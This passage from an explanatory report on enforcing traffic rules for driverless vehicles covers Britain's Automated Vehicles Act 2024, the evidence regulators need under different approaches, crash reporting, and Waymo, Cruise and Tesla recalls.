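A notice can matter even without a fine, because a permit is worth far more to a company than the price of a ticket. In October 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the crash in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian. The larger weakness of notices is that an officer has to see the violation. A vehicle that rolls through an empty junction at night will probably never receive one, although its log would record the violation. The number of notices also depends on how many officers are watching, so it doesn't measure how often vehicles break the rules.

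### Britain's planned regulator

Britain intends to give more of this work to a single regulator for vehicles in use. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the vehicle who is ready to take over will generally be immune from prosecution for what the vehicle does while driving itself.

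Under the Act, the regulator will be able to order a company to correct a problem or put right the harm it caused, or impose a financial penalty. The vehicle's authorisation can also be varied, suspended or withdrawn. The Act uses the term "traffic infraction" for something a vehicle does that would be an offence if a person had been driving. This lets officials apply ordinary traffic law without having to establish what a machine intended or which engineer was careless.

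Many driving errors break no specific traffic rule. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted a published safety standard partly to give officials a basis for acting when a vehicle's performance fell too low. If the regulator uses the draft safety principles for this, an assessor could check, both before and after authorisation, whether the vehicle behaved as a careful and competent driver would.

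The range of sanctions is an advantage over a system that relies mainly on recalls, because the regulator can match its response to the problem. It could fine a company if one vehicle blocked a bus lane, and stop the whole fleet if a fault was still endangering children. But Britain has not yet tested these powers, because it is still preparing the authorisation scheme they depend on.

### What the regulator has to prove

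The four approaches require quite different evidence.

| Approach | What the regulator must show | Main evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed driving rule | The vehicle broke the rule | The vehicle's log, or an outside camera | The breach may have been harmless |
| Outcome standard | The fleet causes more harm than the law allows | Crash reports and distance driven | Many people may be hurt first |
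| Process rule | The company did not manage a risk properly | An audit of its tests, decisions and records | Good procedures can still miss a fault |
| Human-driver benchmark | A careful driver would have done better | A reconstruction, a driver model or an examiner | Experts can choose different comparisons |

Suppose a log shows an automated car following 22 metres behind another at 60 km/h for several seconds, when UN Regulation No. 157 requires 26.7 metres. The breach is clear once the regulator has checked that no other vehicle had just cut in. But if the car responds in half a second and brakes as hard as the one ahead, it needed only 8.3 metres to avoid a collision, so it endangered nobody. A sensible regulator might ask for a correction without imposing a fine, and could still act before a worse version of the software caused a crash.

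Suppose the law instead capped a fleet's injuries at the rate for human drivers in the United States, 77 per 100 million miles, and a company's true rate was 50% higher. Over 39 million miles, the cap would allow 30 injuries, and the company's fleet would average 45. A fleet exactly at the cap would have less than a 5% chance of reaching 40 injuries, so 40 would be good evidence of a breach. The regulator would have about a four-in-five chance of getting that evidence against the company, but by then the fleet would have had about 15 more injuries than the cap allowed.

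Under a process rule, officials could have examined the software release that caused Waymo's school bus problem before anyone was hurt. They could have asked who approved the release and whether Waymo had tested the new predictions near stopped school buses. Waymo's monitoring recorded an early incident on 22 September, and the last vehicle received the correction eight weeks later. An auditor would have to decide whether that was fast enough for a danger to children. If Waymo had tested thoroughly and reacted quickly, it might have complied with the process rule even though its vehicles broke traffic law.

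Whether an automated vehicle meets a human-driver benchmark depends heavily on which human the regulator chooses. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, so the Waymo behaved no worse than several of the drivers around it, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

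In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the crash led to an investigation. Waymo said its system detected the child "immediately" (Education Week, 2026). It also said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a modelled attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

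That comparison measures how well the system reacted, but not whether its starting speed was appropriate. NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle showed "appropriate caution" considering the school, the time of day and the children nearby, which includes how fast it was going before the child appeared. If Waymo's figures are right, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child. Stopping distance under constant braking is proportional to the square of the starting speed, and 17² minus 6² is 253, or almost 16², so the same car braking equally hard from a little under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. A system can therefore react better than a driver model in the last two seconds and still fall short of what a careful driver would have done earlier. To prove that, NHTSA needs to establish how slowly a careful person drives past a school, which no federal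 standard specifies.

### Who holds the data

The company holds most of the evidence under every approach, including the vehicle's logs, the camera recordings, the questions to remote assistants and the history of each software version. Unlike outside cameras, the logs rely on the vehicle's own sensors. If those sensors overestimate the distance to the car ahead by five metres, the log can show a legal gap when the real one was too short.

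In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes soon after they learn of them. Before the order, NHTSA heard about such crashes inconsistently, from the media, the police or the companies themselves. But the order covers only crashes, so it does not require companies to report a vehicle that passes a school bus without crashing. This is probably why the school bus investigation, which began four years after the order took effect, was prompted by a media report.

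Once NHTSA has opened an investigation, it can demand records and answers. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the agency asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested. The agency learned of the 19 incidents there from the district, whose evidence included recordings from its bus cameras. Such evidence is valuable because it does not come from the company under investigation, but few traffic rules have cameras dedicated to enforcing them.

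Automatic reporting can also miss the worst crashes. In a letter about Tesla's driver assistance data, the Office of Senator Markey warned that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the report, and said this had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Regulators can find some of the missing crashes by checking company reports against police and hospital records.

UN Regulation No. 185 will go further than the American order by also requiring reports of some events that are not crashes. Britain's Act lets officials demand information and makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information. These powers are necessary because a company that reported honestly could otherwise be worse off than one that reported little. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

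The public sees much less of this material. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. The totals in the school bus query are hidden, so outsiders cannot calculate whether Waymo's violations became rarer. Publishing the number of violations and the distance driven would not reveal how the software works.

### Is enforcement by recall too unpredictable?

Manufacturers object that they learn what a recall requires only after they have designed the vehicle. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was in use for 15 months before the company met with NHTSA, which had published no federal rule against it.

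This objection is weak for stop signs and school buses, because traffic law already set out what the companies had to do. It is much stronger for emergency scenes and for "appropriate caution" near a school. Two reasonable engineers could choose different speeds past a row of parked cars, and neither could know which speed NHTSA would later call a defect. The agency's planned competency tests would help, but so far it has offered much less on first responders. In the interview that Claims Journal carried, Morrison said the agency wanted to "set a bit of a mark" for discussions with the companies, which is far from a requirement that manufacturers can test their vehicles against before sale.

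Critics also say that recalls come too late. The recalls in the Tesla and school bus cases came before any known collision, so recalls can happen before anyone is injured. But they happen only after vehicles have behaved dangerously on public roads, near people who never agreed to take part.

Supporters reply that one software update can correct a whole fleet, whereas a ticket changes at most one driver's habits. Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones shows how quickly this can happen. Its vehicles had entered closed or partly closed sections 13 times in April and May 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the company began updating the 3,871 affected systems on 16 June and had finished updating the driverless vehicles by 29 June.

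However, a fast correction is useful only if it works. After six of those entries in April, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its vehicles handled closures. On 18 May seven more vehicles entered construction zones, this time partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* also reports that an earlier software patch had failed to stop vehicles from driving into floods. The school bus fault was itself introduced by a fleet-wide update. Regulators should therefore require on-road evidence that a repair has worked before they close a case, as NHTSA is now seeking for the school buses.

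The fleet can also stop driving in the affected places while engineers look for the cause. Waymo took its vehicles off motorways after the May incidents, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that the company added operating limits while it worked on a permanent fix for how its vehicles handle flooded roads. But Waymo chose these limits itself, and Axios reports that it declined when the Austin school district asked it to keep its vehicles away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. California's motor vehicle department could impose such a limit through a permit, and Britain's regulator will be able to do so through an authorisation. NHTSA can do this directly mainly for the few vehicles that need an exemption from its standards.
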